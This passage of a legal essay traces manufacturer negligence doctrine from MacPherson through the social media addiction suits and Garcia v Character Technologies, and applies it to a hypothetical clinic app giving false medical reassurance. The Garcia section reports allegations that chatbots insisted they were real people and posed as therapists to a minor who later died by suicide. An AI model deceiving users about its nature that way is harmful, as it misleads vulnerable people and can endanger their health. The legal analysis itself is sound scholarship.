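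Crouch thought that decisions since 1916 had removed any doubt that the rule covered component makers. It now applied equally to "a component part or an assembled entity", so the maker of either could be liable to a person it had no contract with if its negligence created an unreasonable risk of serious bodily injury, and no judge dissented.

The bottle had small ridges in the glass, which could start a crack when the bottle touched something cold. Peerless knew what the bottles were for and knew that they sometimes exploded. Yet it examined only six out of every 2,880, and only to check that the glass had cooled properly. It said there was no practical way to look for ridges. The jury accepted evidence that bottle makers usually dipped bottles in hot water and then in cold, which would have exposed the weakness, so Peerless lost.

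Minck got a new trial. It had tested one or two bottles in every gross at ninety pounds of pressure, although it filled them to only thirty-five. Its staff also washed every bottle and examined it under a strong light. Crouch said that Minck had its own duty to test and could not simply rely on a reputable supplier. But no evidence showed that Minck knew about ridged glass or that other bottlers took more precautions.

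This result undercuts Cardozo's reason for doubt. He supposed that a defective part would usually hurt someone only if the next company was careless too. On the evidence in Smith, the next company took reasonable care and still failed to catch the defective bottle. The same could easily happen with a language model, because a software company might test thousands of medical questions and miss a phrasing that produces dangerous advice.

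Crouch also weakened the condition about new tests. He wrote that the likelihood of tests by the bottler did not excuse the bottle maker, and that such tests were "merely evidential facts" in deciding what reasonable care required. On that view, a New York developer whose contract told its customer to test the model could use the clause as evidence that it had been careful, but the clause would not by itself show that the developer owed the patient no duty.

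Judges continued to disagree about how far the rule reached. Van Voorhis, dissenting in *Mueller v. Teichner* (1959), complained that the ruling under appeal went beyond anything in MacPherson or Smith. Strict liability also took longer to reach component makers in New York than negligence did. In Goldberg v Kollsman Instrument Corp (1963), which arose from an air crash, the Court of Appeals held that the aircraft's manufacturer could be liable without proof of carelessness, but declined "for the present at least" to extend this to the company that had supplied the altimeter. After the court broadened strict liability again in 1973, the Appellate Division held that a judge had been wrong to dismiss a claim against a component maker.

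### What MacPherson changed

The law professors Goldberg and Zipursky think Cardozo held in MacPherson that manufacturers owe a duty of care to the class of people whom a badly made product would probably injure. They reject a popular scholarly reading that he replaced duties to particular people with a general duty to the whole world, noting that he began by considering whether Buick owed a duty to someone like MacPherson. He dropped the requirement of a contract, but the relationship between the parties can still affect what one owes the other, as it does between doctors and patients. If Goldberg and Zipursky are right, a person harmed by an AI system still has to show that they belong to a group the developer's carelessness would foreseeably endanger.

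They also argue that Cardozo meant what he wrote, and reject the theory, held by Richard Posner among others, that he was making social policy and disguising it as a study of old cases. In Devlin, the court had already based liability on how dangerous the scaffold was when badly built, and it had allowed claims without privity in both of the manufacturers' cases it decided in the decade before MacPherson. This fits Lahav's argument, in *A Revisionist History of Products Liability*, that manufacturers generally owed a duty to consumers well before 1916. The account is convincing for Devlin and the coffee urn, but it does little to address Bartlett's wagon.

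Many textbooks present MacPherson as the first step towards strict product liability. Goldberg and Zipursky disagree, because Buick lost only after a jury found it careless, though they concede that the evidence for this was "hardly overwhelming". In Adams v Bullock (1919), a boy got an electric shock when a long wire he was dangling from a bridge touched a trolley company's line. Cardozo ruled for the company because it had no particular reason to expect such an accident there, and insulating the whole system would have gone far beyond reasonable care. An AI developer could make the same argument if its model failed in a way that nobody had reason to expect and no reasonable precaution would have prevented.

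### Slow progress in the lower courts

New York's lower courts were slow to follow MacPherson. Van Detta (2026), in *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, surveys their decisions over the next few decades and finds that they hindered it about as often as they helped. Later in 1916, a mechanic who had hurt his hand on a broken toilet valve handle lost because the judge thought the handle no more dangerous than a broom or a shovel. In 1937, an appeals court in Manhattan ruled against a smoker cut by a piece of blade inside a cigarette, but the next year it ruled for a smoker whose cigarette had exploded. Courts in the same area rejected claims over beds, vacuum cleaners and shoe heels but allowed them over coffee urns and women's dresses.

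Van Detta builds on a 1955 article by a New York lawyer, Robert Martin Davis, to explain how later courts narrowed MacPherson. Judges kept asking whether a product was dangerous in itself, but Cardozo's test was whether it would be dangerous if carelessly made. They often decided the question themselves rather than leaving it to a jury. When a plaintiff had failed to prove negligence, courts sometimes ruled instead that MacPherson did not cover that kind of product, which made it harder for the next person injured by one to sue. New York courts also began to require that a defect be hidden, which barred suits over obvious dangers until the Court of Appeals abandoned the requirement in 1976.

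Van Detta partly blames Cardozo, who played down how much he was changing the law and buried key points in a long paragraph. The Court of Appeals also missed a chance to clarify the rule in 1936, when it upheld a $3,000 verdict for a man burned by a coffee urn with a defective handle. The majority wrote no opinion, so the only explanation lower courts got was a complaint in dissent that the ruling carried MacPherson too far.

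The cigarette cases look arbitrary. Van Detta also calls the toilet handle ruling erroneous, but that is harder to show, because Cardozo required a probable danger to life and limb and a broken handle does not usually threaten either. Part of the trouble was therefore Cardozo's own test. A judge could easily repeat the mistake with AI by deciding whether chatbots in general are dangerous. A chatbot that suggests recipes and one that advises patients after surgery may run on the same model, but the foreseeable injuries from careless development are very different.

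### Ultramares and financial loss

Cardozo's rule in MacPherson was about physical danger, and in Ultramares Corp v Touche (1931) he refused to extend it to ordinary financial loss. An accounting firm had certified the balance sheet of a company that was in fact insolvent, and a lender who relied on the certificate lost its money. Cardozo held that the lender, which had no contract with the accountants, could not sue them for negligence, although they could still be liable for fraud.

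In the passage that Goldberg and Zipursky quote, Cardozo warned that one careless slip might expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Lord Abinger had a similar fear, but Cardozo was writing about a balance sheet that any number of lenders and investors might read.

Ultramares is likely to help AI developers, since a language model also produces statements that huge numbers of people may rely on. It would directly support a developer against a patient who overpays because the clinic's app misquoted the price of a scan. It would help much less if the app's error caused a physical injury, such as a blood clot. In Thomas v Winchester, the dealer was liable for a poisoning caused by a false label, even though the label was also only words.

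### Donoghue v Stevenson

Britain took a similar step in 1932. May Donoghue said a friend had bought her a ginger beer at a café in Paisley, Scotland, and she fell ill after the remains of a decomposed snail came out of the bottle. She had no contract with the café or with David Stevenson, who made the drink. The House of Lords held by three to two that Stevenson could owe her a duty of care, and Lord Atkin cited Cardozo's opinion with approval.

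Atkin is best known for saying that people must take reasonable care not to injure their "neighbour", meaning anyone so closely affected by their acts that they ought to have that person in mind. His rule for manufacturers was narrower and covered goods that the maker intended to reach the consumer as they left the factory, with no reasonable possibility of anyone examining them on the way. The ginger beer came in a sealed bottle of dark glass, so neither the café owner nor Donoghue could have seen a snail in it.

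This limit has much the same effect as Cardozo's "without new tests", and it raises the same difficulty when a software company can test and adjust a model before patients use it. The House of Lords ruled only on the facts that Donoghue alleged, as American judges do on a motion to dismiss. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether there was a snail in the bottle.

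## The social media cases: negligence claims over software that may not be a product

MacPherson's wheel, the soda bottle and the ginger beer were physical objects, so nobody had to argue about whether they were products. Whether software is a product is disputed, and judges have examined the question closely in suits against social media companies. Thousands of young people allege that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube addicted them and damaged their health. A California judge dismissed claims that the platforms were defective products but let a claim for ordinary negligence continue, and in March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable. It mattered to the judge's reasoning that these plaintiffs used the platforms themselves, with no dealer or clinic in between.

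### Charts, mushrooms and a risk score

American courts often start from the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers. Section 19 defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things, such as real property and electricity, count if they are distributed and used in much the same way. The section does not mention software. Services are not products, even when a business sells them.

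Courts have been even less willing to treat information as a product than to treat software as one. In Winter v G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* when picking wild mushrooms, ate them, and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the physical book was a product but the information in it was not. The judges feared that liability without fault would discourage people from sharing ideas. They also rejected the negligence claim, because a publisher has no duty to check that its authors are right.

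The readers had cited cases about aeronautical charts. In one, Fluor Corp v Jeppesen (1985), a California appeals court applied strict liability to a chart that omitted the highest land near an airport. The Winter court compared a chart to a compass, and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass. It added that software that "fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might be like the chart. Plaintiffs' lawyers still quote this remark, although the case did not involve software.

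The clinic's app resembles both the book and the chart. "Some swelling is normal" could appear in a medical handbook. But the app, unlike a handbook, takes in one patient's symptoms and returns an answer about them, and a patient who acts on that answer is using the app somewhat as a pilot uses a chart.

Rodgers v Christie (2020) shows how the definition of a product can defeat a third party's claim. New Jersey courts were using a risk score, developed by a charitable foundation, to help decide which defendants to release before trial. June Rodgers alleged that a man released under this system murdered her son days later, and she sued the foundation under the state's product liability statute. The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of her claim because the foundation did not distribute the score commercially, and because the judges regarded the score as information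 and guidance, unlike tangible goods. A company that sells access to a language model could not argue that it has no commercial distribution, but it could certainly argue that it provides information. The decision is non-precedential, so it does not bind later courts.

A California case, Hardin v PDX (2014), is closer to our patient's and came out better for the plaintiff. A company supplied software that pharmacies used to print drug warnings. Someone had modified it so that pharmacies could print a shortened version that left out the most serious warning, and a customer who took the drug went blind. She sued the software company for negligence and product liability, and the court let the case proceed. She argued that the program itself was defective, rather than the information it printed, and the company had not shown that this argument must fail. The court did not hold that the program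 was a product.

### Judge Kuhl's ruling of October 2023

Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles oversees the coordinated social media suits in California's state courts. In a 300-page joint complaint, the plaintiffs blamed their injuries on endless feeds, autoplaying videos, nighttime notifications, weak age checks, and rewards such as Snapchat's "streaks", which users lose if they stop sending messages. Three minors' individual complaints served as tests. Their alleged injuries included anorexia, bulimia, depression and a suicide attempt.

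In *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court dismissed four product liability claims: two for strict liability, one for negligent design and one for negligent failure to warn. She let the general negligence claim continue, along with a claim that Meta had fraudulently concealed the dangers of its platforms. Because the companies had filed a demurrer, she had to accept the plaintiffs' allegations as true.

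Kuhl relied in part on the history of strict product liability. Courts created it partly to get around privity, since consumers seldom bought directly from the manufacturer, and partly because carelessness inside a factory was hard to prove. Social media users deal directly with the platform, so privity is not an obstacle for them. The plaintiffs also alleged that the companies had built the harmful features on purpose, not that they had missed a hidden flaw.

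Kuhl also thought the usual tests for a defective design would not work, and compared using product law here to fitting "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole". Under those tests, a jury may consider what an ordinary consumer expects of a product, or weigh the benefits of its design against the risks. A jury can do either for a lawnmower, but social media users want different things. A grandmother may want only to see pictures of her grandchildren, while a business wants customers, and the algorithm adapts to each of them.

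Much of this applies to a language model, which has even more uses than a social network and answers each person differently. But the point about privity does not apply to the clinic's patient, who has no direct relationship with the developer. By Kuhl's own account of its history, product liability was meant to help people in that position, and a lawyer for the patient could cite that account to argue that the model is a product.

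SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, a commentary on California law, argues that Kuhl confused what users see with what the company made. Users see different feeds, but they all get the same software, just as people can use the same hammer to build a house or hang a picture. The comparison works well for a missing parental control, since every user lacks it. It is less convincing for a recommendation algorithm, which, unlike a hammer, adjusts itself based on each user's behavior.

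Other judges applying California law have disagreed about whether apps can be treated as products. In Neville v Snap, families alleged that Snapchat's design had helped dealers sell fentanyl to minors who then died. The trial judge let the product claims continue and called the choice between tangible product and service a "false dichotomy". A federal court dismissed product claims over Snapchat with little discussion. Two California courts treated Uber's app as part of a transport service, while a federal court treated it as a product.

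### A duty without a contract

The negligence claim did not depend on any of this. California's Civil Code makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care in managing their property or person, so a plaintiff does not need a special reason for the duty, and a defendant has to persuade the court to make an exception. Courts decide whether to do so by weighing the factors in Rowland v Christian (1968), which include how foreseeable the harm was, how closely it is connected to the defendant's conduct, how blameworthy that conduct was, and what burden a duty would impose.

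Kuhl found that foreseeability strongly favored the plaintiffs, who alleged that the companies intended the heavy use and knew from their own research that it could harm children. According to the complaint, a 2018 internal Snap study found that over a third of users thought it extremely or very important to keep a streak going. The companies had complete control over the platforms, and the users were children. The companies made no argument about blame or the policy of preventing future harm, and did not show that insurance would be hard to get.

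The companies argued that a duty to prevent addiction would have no limit, which was Lord Abinger's worry in Winterbottom. Kuhl was unimpressed and said they had misleadingly quoted a California Supreme Court decision to support the argument. The companies also compared the plaintiffs to a teenager who attends several high schools and sues them all without saying which one caused the harm. Kuhl replied that each plaintiff had named the platforms they used and that a jury could decide how much each platform contributed.

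Kuhl relied on a scooter case that is more useful to our patient than Kuhl's own ruling. In Hacala v Bird Rides (2023), a pedestrian who had no contract with the rental company tripped just after twilight on an electric scooter that a customer had left in a bad place. An appeals court held that the company owed her a duty because it could locate its scooters through its app, had failed to move badly parked ones, and knew that pedestrians could not see them in the dark. Like that company, a developer that runs a model on its own servers still has some control over it after a customer starts using it.

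Foreseeable harm does not always create a duty of care. In Kuciemba v Victory Woodworks (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted that employers could foresee workers carrying COVID-19 home to their families, but it refused to impose a duty to those families because the burden on employers and the community would be too great. Another California court refused to hold Apple responsible for a crash caused by a driver using its video-chat app, because the link between the app and the crash was too weak. An AI developer would want a court to treat its case like Apple's rather than the scooter company's.

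### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a federal law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A platform is therefore usually not liable for a user's defamatory post, or for deciding whether to remove it. The companies argued that this barred the whole case, because people scroll through a feed only to see what others have posted.

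Kuhl disagreed, because the test is whether the duty arises from the company's role as a publisher. Her main precedent was Lemmon v Snap (2021), in which two boys died in a car crash after one of them used a Snapchat filter that displayed his speed. Their parents alleged that users believed the app would reward them for reaching 100 miles an hour. The Ninth Circuit let the negligent design claim continue because Snap could have made the filter safer without changing anything its users posted. In another case, a man bought fatal drugs from a dealer he had met through a website. The same court found the site immune because the harm came from other people's messages. Kuhl thought streaks, autoplay and night-time notifications were like the speed filter.

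California procedure also helped the plaintiffs. A judge cannot use a demurrer to dismiss only part of a claim, so one valid theory keeps the whole claim alive. Kuhl noticed that some allegations, such as those about posts promoting extreme thinness, seemed to blame other people's content. She did not have to decide whether Section 230 barred them, and she accepted that a jury might eventually find that such content caused the harm.

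On free speech, the companies cited McCollum v CBS (1988), in which a California court rejected a suit blaming a young man's suicide on song lyrics. Kuhl relied on Weirum v RKO General (1975), in which the state's supreme court held a radio station liable for a death on the road after its contest sent listeners racing through city streets for cash. The court reasoned that the First Amendment does not excuse a physical injury just because words caused it. Kuhl compared the platforms' design features to the paper and binding of a book of Shakespeare's sonnets, not to the poems, using an image from the Winter case.

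That comparison is awkward for people harmed by a chatbot, because they often object to the content itself, the equivalent of the poem. The clinic's patient, for example, objects to what the app said about the swollen calf. Section 230 should be less of an obstacle, since the answer came from the model and not from another user, though a developer may still try the defense. Free speech defenses and Winter could be bigger obstacles. The patient's best replies are Weirum and the fact that the app answered one person's question about their own body, which differs from publishing a book to the general public.

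Companies that lose a Section 230 argument early must also litigate the rest of the case before they can appeal. Meta tried to appeal immediately in the parallel federal litigation. In August, Judge Nguyen's opinion for the Ninth Circuit in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) held that the court could not yet hear the appeal because Section 230 can be a defense to liability but does not make a company immune from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief for the plaintiffs, notes that companies therefore cannot use an immediate appeal to delay handing over documents. For plaintiffs who have to prove what happened inside a company, this may matter as much as the ruling on duty.

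### Feature by feature

In November 2023, a month after Kuhl's ruling, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers decided a similar motion in the federal cases she oversees in Oakland. She also had to assume that the allegations were true. She considered each feature separately and declined to say whether a whole platform was a product. According to SCOCAblog, she held that particular functions could be products if people use and receive them much as they do tangible goods. Parental controls are a good example, since many ordinary goods have child locks.

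She applied Section 230 in the same way. Claims about weak parental controls, poor age checks and appearance-altering filters could continue, but the statute barred claims about endless feeds and recommendation algorithms. Kuhl had treated continuous scrolling as the company's own conduct, so the two judges reached opposite results on one of the central allegations. Goldman (2024), a law professor, writes in the blog post *Court Dismisses School Districts’ Lawsuits Over Social Media “Addiction”* that both judges were wrong about Section 230.

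The federal approach would suit an AI case quite well. A court could separate the wording of the clinic app's reply from the lack of any function that sends patients with warning signs to a nurse. The missing function looks much more like a design defect. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida drew a similar line when allowing product claims over a chatbot app in Garcia v Character Technologies. The approach is harder to apply when the dangerous feature is the model's tendency to give a certain kind of answer, because then the design and the words are nearly the same.

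### The K.G.M. verdict

The first California trial concerned a young woman known as K.G.M., who said she had become addicted to the platforms as a child. In November 2025 the Los Angeles County Superior Court (2025) again rejected Meta's argument that her claims were really about other people's content, and the case went to a jury.

Because of the 2023 ruling, the jurors could not find the platforms defective under product law. They had to decide instead whether each company had failed to take reasonable care and whether that failure had harmed K.G.M. In March 2026 they found against both Meta, for Instagram, and Google, for YouTube. According to AEI's *Public school districts and social media addiction*, they awarded her a total of $6 million in compensatory and punitive damages. The jurors evidently thought the companies had been worse than careless, because California allows punitive damages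 only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud.

In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports, and the companies also failed to get a new trial. Higher courts may still disagree, particularly about Section 230. But K.G.M. proved her case to a jury, which most plaintiffs in AI suits have not yet had the chance to do.

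One verdict does not decide the other cases. The American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026) reports more than 3,300 suits in California's state courts and about 2,400 in the federal proceeding. Meta has since settled with state attorneys general, but legal observers cited in California Courts Newsroom's *Meta settlement leaves thousands of youth-harm cases unresolved* (2026) say the deal does not bind individual plaintiffs. Before the next state trials, the two sides argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Such evidence could help the companies attribute a teenager's depression to other causes, and an AI developer defending a suit over a user's mental health would look for similar evidence. The clinic's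 patient would have an easier time proving causation, because doctors understand how an untreated clot reaches the lungs.

### The school districts

School districts also sued, seeking the cost of counseling and dealing with disruption that they blamed on the platforms. Kuhl considered four of their complaints in Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2024) and ruled against them. Insurance Journal (2024) reports that she rejected their nuisance claim because the districts are not addicted to social media themselves and the addiction does not physically injure them. Goldman, though he dislikes her ruling on Section 230, thought this result obvious.

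The districts, from California, Florida, Washington and Rhode Island, appealed. *California court questions schools districts' bid to recover social media costs* (Dinzeo, 2026) describes an August hearing at which the appeals judges doubted that companies could be made to cover such costs. In November the judges declined to revive the claims, agreeing with Kuhl that the districts could not sue for negligence or nuisance, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

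The distinction here is between the injured person and an institution that pays because of the injury. It has little to do with contracts, since the students could sue over their own injuries. By the same logic, our patient could have a claim against the developer, while the patient's employer, short of a worker for two months, probably would not. Cardozo drew a comparable line in Ultramares, where the lender had lost only money.

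Gonzalez Rogers, in the federal court for the Northern District of California, was more receptive. She mostly rejected the companies' argument that the districts' injuries were too remote, but held that Section 230 and the First Amendment barred much of the districts' case. In February 2026 she let claims by a rural Kentucky district, whose suit is one of more than 1,000 like it, go to trial (Bloomberg Law, *Social Media Giants Lose Last Bid to Avoid Trials With Schools*, 2026). Meta settled that May, before the trial (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Sidesteps School Social Media Lawsuit*, 2026). According to *Social media addiction lawsuits for school districts*, a page by the plaintiffs' firm Class Law Group, the Kentucky district's settlements with Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok total about $27 million. The firm expects the next federal school trials in February 2027. Californian appeals judges and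 a federal judge disagree about whether a school district is too remote to sue over much the same losses, and no jury has yet considered a district's claim in the federal cases.

### Choi and Sharkey

Legal scholars disagree about which body of law best fits AI. Bryan Choi prefers negligence because it focuses on the people who build and manage AI systems. A court would consider how they chose the training data, what they tested and how they responded to warnings. Kuhl reasoned similarly when she wrote that liability should depend on the companies' conduct.

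Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, argues for applying products liability law to AI in *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024). She draws on the example of medical devices, which the Food and Drug Administration and the tort system already regulate together. The agency has had to adapt its rules to software that keeps learning as people use it, and Sharkey wants it to rely less on approval before sale and more on monitoring afterwards. Until regulators have such a system, she argues, products liability suits can deter careless companies and reveal information about the dangers. In earlier work on online marketplaces, she argued for putting liability on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

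Her medical example is a good answer to Kuhl's objection that a product must be static, since regulators already treat changing software as a device. It also matters for Choi's position, because a patient suing over a defect can begin with the model and its answers instead of the developer's internal records. Choi responds that the difference between product liability and negligence is small, since most product questions already depend on reasonableness. For a design defect, the Restatement generally requires the plaintiff to show a reasonable alternative design. An alternative car wheel is easy to describe, but showing an alternative design for a language model may take an expensive expert and a lot of computing power, and retraining the model to recognize clots might make its other answers worse.

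Choi has the better argument on present law, and K.G.M. won without calling Instagram a product. But she had used the platforms directly, and she sued companies that had studied their own users. Someone who encountered a model only through a clinic's app may find it much harder to show what the developer knew, so there is a practical reason to want Sharkey's approach available as well. Whether software is labeled a product can also affect negligence claims. Kuhl dismissed the claims for negligent design and negligent failure to warn because the plaintiffs had based them on product law, and she left open whether a claim for negligent failure to warn could exist outside product law. A lawyer for the clinic's patient would be wise to plead failure to warn both under product law and outside it.

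## Garcia v Character Technologies: the company behind the model

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. She sued Character Technologies, which made the chatbot app he had used, and Google, which did not run the app. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims continue against both companies. Conway had to take Garcia's allegations as true because she was deciding motions to dismiss, and the parties settled before Garcia had to prove them. On those allegations, Google was in a similar position to the developer in the clinic example, because another company's app stood between it and the person harmed.

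### The app and Google's part in it

On Character.AI, people exchange messages with chatbots, called Characters, that play fictional figures, celebrities or people whom users invent. The app was free, with a premium version at $9.99 a month, and until August 2024 it was rated for ages 12 and over. Garcia alleged that its maker, Character Technologies, had programmed the chatbots to seem human. They stuttered, displayed the dots that show someone is typing, and often insisted they were real people. Some presented themselves as therapists.

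Setzer downloaded the app in April 2023. According to the complaint, he became addicted within a couple of months, spent more time alone, quit his basketball team and did worse at school. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but did not know about the app and blamed social media. Setzer paid for the premium version, so he may have had a contract with Character Technologies. Garcia disaffirmed any such contract, cancelling it because Setzer was a minor. Conway mentioned no contract between Setzer and Google.

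Google's alleged involvement began before the app existed. Two of its engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, developed LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation. In 2021 they wanted to release it publicly, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some Google employees had warned that people might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text and treat it as if someone were accountable for it. Garcia alleged that Google still encouraged the two men to stay and keep developing the technology, and that they began work on their own company while Google employed them. They left in November 2021 to found Character Technologies, which released its chatbots on the web about a year later.

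In May 2023 Character Technologies became a customer of Google's cloud computing service, which supplied specialized chips to run its model. Google received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. On 2 August 2024 the companies announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google took a non-exclusive license to the model and rehired both founders and several key employees. Garcia alleged that the founders had set up the company to get around Google's safety rules and protect Google's brand, then returned to Google, leaving "a shell of a company".

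The dates weaken part of this account. Google took the license five months after Setzer died, so the license could not have contributed to his death, although a jury might have treated it as evidence of how close the companies were. The cloud partnership began about a month after he downloaded the app. Only the claim that Google helped create the model covers the period before the download, and Garcia pleaded a central part of that claim "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they believe but cannot yet show.

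### Google as the supplier of a component

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI and was only an investor and service provider. The dispute was about what Google had contributed to the app. Before 1916 a manufacturer would probably have argued first that it had no contract with the victim, but Conway recorded no such argument from Google on the negligence or product claims.

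In MacPherson, Cardozo left open whether an injured person could sue the maker of a component. Florida courts now follow section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, under which a component maker can be liable if a defect in the component caused the harm. Even if the component was sound, its maker can be liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the design of the finished product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm. For example, a brake pad maker can be liable for harm caused by a pad that crumbles. It can also be liable for harm caused by a good pad that is wrong for a heavy truck, if it substantially helped the truck company design the pad into the brakes.

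Conway first explained that Google had not supplied a component if Garcia meant only that Character Technologies had used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public. She relied on Levine v Wyeth, a 2010 decision about drug labels. The plaintiff in Levine argued that brand-name drug companies had supplied part of the generic product because generic makers had copied the wording of their labels, and the court rejected that argument. On this reasoning, a laboratory that publishes a method does not become a supplier to everyone who uses it.

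Besides copying, Garcia alleged in her complaint that Character.AI "was designed and developed on Google's architecture" and that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to it. Conway accepted this as an allegation that Google had supplied a component. However, "architecture" could mean the transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that most language models use. If so, the allegation is another claim about public technology. At that stage Garcia did not have to say whether Character Technologies had received code, a trained model or only ideas that its founders remembered.

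Conway also found enough in the complaint to suggest that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. She relied on the cloud partnership and on Garcia's claim that without Google's chips Character.AI "wouldn't be a product". Unless the company was already using Google's chips, that claim is hard to reconcile with the complaint's dates, which put the web version's release months before the partnership.

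She contrasted Google with the seat maker in Bearint v Johnson Controls, a 2006 decision from the same federal district. Johnson Controls had worked with the car maker Saturn on designing seats for Saturn's 1995 cars. The court held that this was not substantial participation because "most components are designed to operate within an assembled final product", so some cooperation is normal.

The comparison favors Garcia less than Conway suggested. A company that designs a seat together with the car maker directly influences how the seat fits the car, while a company that rents out chips may have no influence on the app that runs on them. Google's alleged involvement was greater than the seat maker's only if the cloud service is counted together with the alleged supply of the model. If discovery had shown that Google contributed only computing power, Bearint would have been a good reason to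 rule for Google.

Conway did not say which of the two situations in section 5 Garcia's allegations fitted. The defect she identified was the human-like nature of the language model, which suggests a defective component. But she also wrote that integrating the model had made the app defective, which is the wording of the rule on participation. The difference would have mattered at trial, because a plaintiff who proves that the model itself was defective does not need to prove that its supplier helped to build the app.

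In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, called it historic that Google could be liable as a component maker for supplying the app's digital infrastructure. Google replied that it had no role in creating, designing or running the app or any of its components. Bergman's description is broader than the ruling. The allegations listed in law professor Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* nearly all concern the unusual history of the two companies. Google had employed Character.AI's founders and allegedly built the first version of its model, which few cloud providers have done for a customer.

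The clinic's patient would have an easier time on this point, because the developer sells access to its own model and could not argue that the software company had merely used similar technology. The developer would argue instead that the model was sound and that the software company had chosen a general-purpose tool for a medical job. The patient would answer either that a model prone to false reassurance is defective in any app, or that the developer had helped adapt it for patients. Ordinary access on standard terms would probably not count as substantial participation, since the seat maker's joint design work did not. The patient would have a much better argument if the developer's engineers had trained a special version on clinic data or had written the app's instructions with the software company.

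### Aiding and abetting

Garcia's other theory was that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. She had to allege that Character Technologies had committed a wrong, that Google actually knew of it, and that Google gave substantial help. Carelessly failing to notice the wrong is not enough. Conway compared the claim to a case in which a bank's own investigators had looked into a fraudster's accounts and quickly concluded that the activity was unusual. She thought Google's internal research on LaMDA could similarly support an inference that it knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product.

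That inference requires an extra step, because the research concerned Google's own models. Google could have known that LaMDA was risky without knowing what Character Technologies had done to reduce the risk in its app. Unlike a jury, Conway had to draw reasonable inferences in Garcia's favor.

Google had difficulty contesting substantial help because its service did not look routine. In Twitter v Taamneh (2023), the US Supreme Court had refused to hold social media companies liable for assisting the terrorist group ISIS, which had used their platforms just as anyone else could. Conway distinguished Google's cloud services because, according to the complaint, Google offered them only to highly sophisticated customers and tailored them to Character Technologies' needs.

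This theory would rarely help the clinic's patient. A developer with thousands of business customers will seldom know that a particular app is giving dangerous advice unless someone reports it. And if the developer sells the same access to everyone, it can compare itself to Twitter. The patient would do better to argue that the developer had a duty to find out about the dangerous advice.

### A duty to people in the zone of risk

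The defendants argued that Garcia's negligence claim failed because they owed Setzer no duty. Florida law does not usually make one person responsible for preventing another's suicide. An exception covers a defendant who has taken custody and control of the person, as a hospital does when it admits a patient. Garcia conceded that nobody had physical custody of her son, but argued that Character Technologies' control over the app, which she said it aimed at minors, created a special relationship with him. Conway found that she had cited no authority for this.

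Conway found a duty on another ground. In McCain v Florida Power (1992), the Florida Supreme Court held that a legal duty arises whenever someone's activity "creates a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others", which it described as a "zone of risk". A later Florida decision added that the defendant must be in a position to control the risk. Conway thought the complaint was full of allegations that the defendants knew the dangers. She wrote that by releasing Character.AI to the public, they had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control, so they had a duty to reduce it or see that others took sufficient precautions.

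In this passage Conway treated all the defendants together. In her complaint, Garcia also blamed all of them for making and selling the software, but she alleged that Character Technologies launched the app. Conway did not separately consider what Google owed to a user of another company's app, or what reasonable care would have required of Google. She addressed the founders' position on negligence separately only in a footnote, where she explained that her jurisdiction over them would depend on attributing the company's acts to them.

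The wording of Garcia's complaint contributed to this. Google had objected that five of the eight claims against it referred to the defendants collectively. Conway agreed that the complaint was "not a model of clarity" but found that it told each defendant enough about the case against it. That may be a fair standard for a complaint, but whether a defendant owes a duty of care depends on what that particular defendant did.

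There are two plausible arguments that Google owed Setzer a duty. Google arguably created the risk if, as alleged, it developed the model. It also had some control, because it could have refused to supply chips or insisted on safety measures as a condition. Both arguments face difficulties. Google had declined to release LaMDA, which is some evidence of care. And if the power to cut off a customer were enough control to create a duty, Character Technologies' electricity supplier would owe one too.

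A developer that runs its model on its own servers has much more control over it than Google allegedly had over Character.AI. It can change the model, test its answers to common medical questions and cut off a customer whose app is harming people. On Conway's reasoning, the clinic's patient would therefore have a stronger argument that the developer owed them a duty of care than Setzer's mother had against Google.

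Conway was equally general about warnings. Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers. The defendants objected that she had not alleged that she monitored his use of technology or usually read software warnings, but Conway knew of no authority requiring her to allege either. Google, however, had no obvious way to warn the app's users. It could have warned Character Technologies, whose founders had worked on LaMDA at Google when Google employees raised their concerns. Conway did not need to decide whether warning the intermediary would be enough, which is an important question for any developer that supplies a model to businesses.

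### Describing the risk broadly or narrowly

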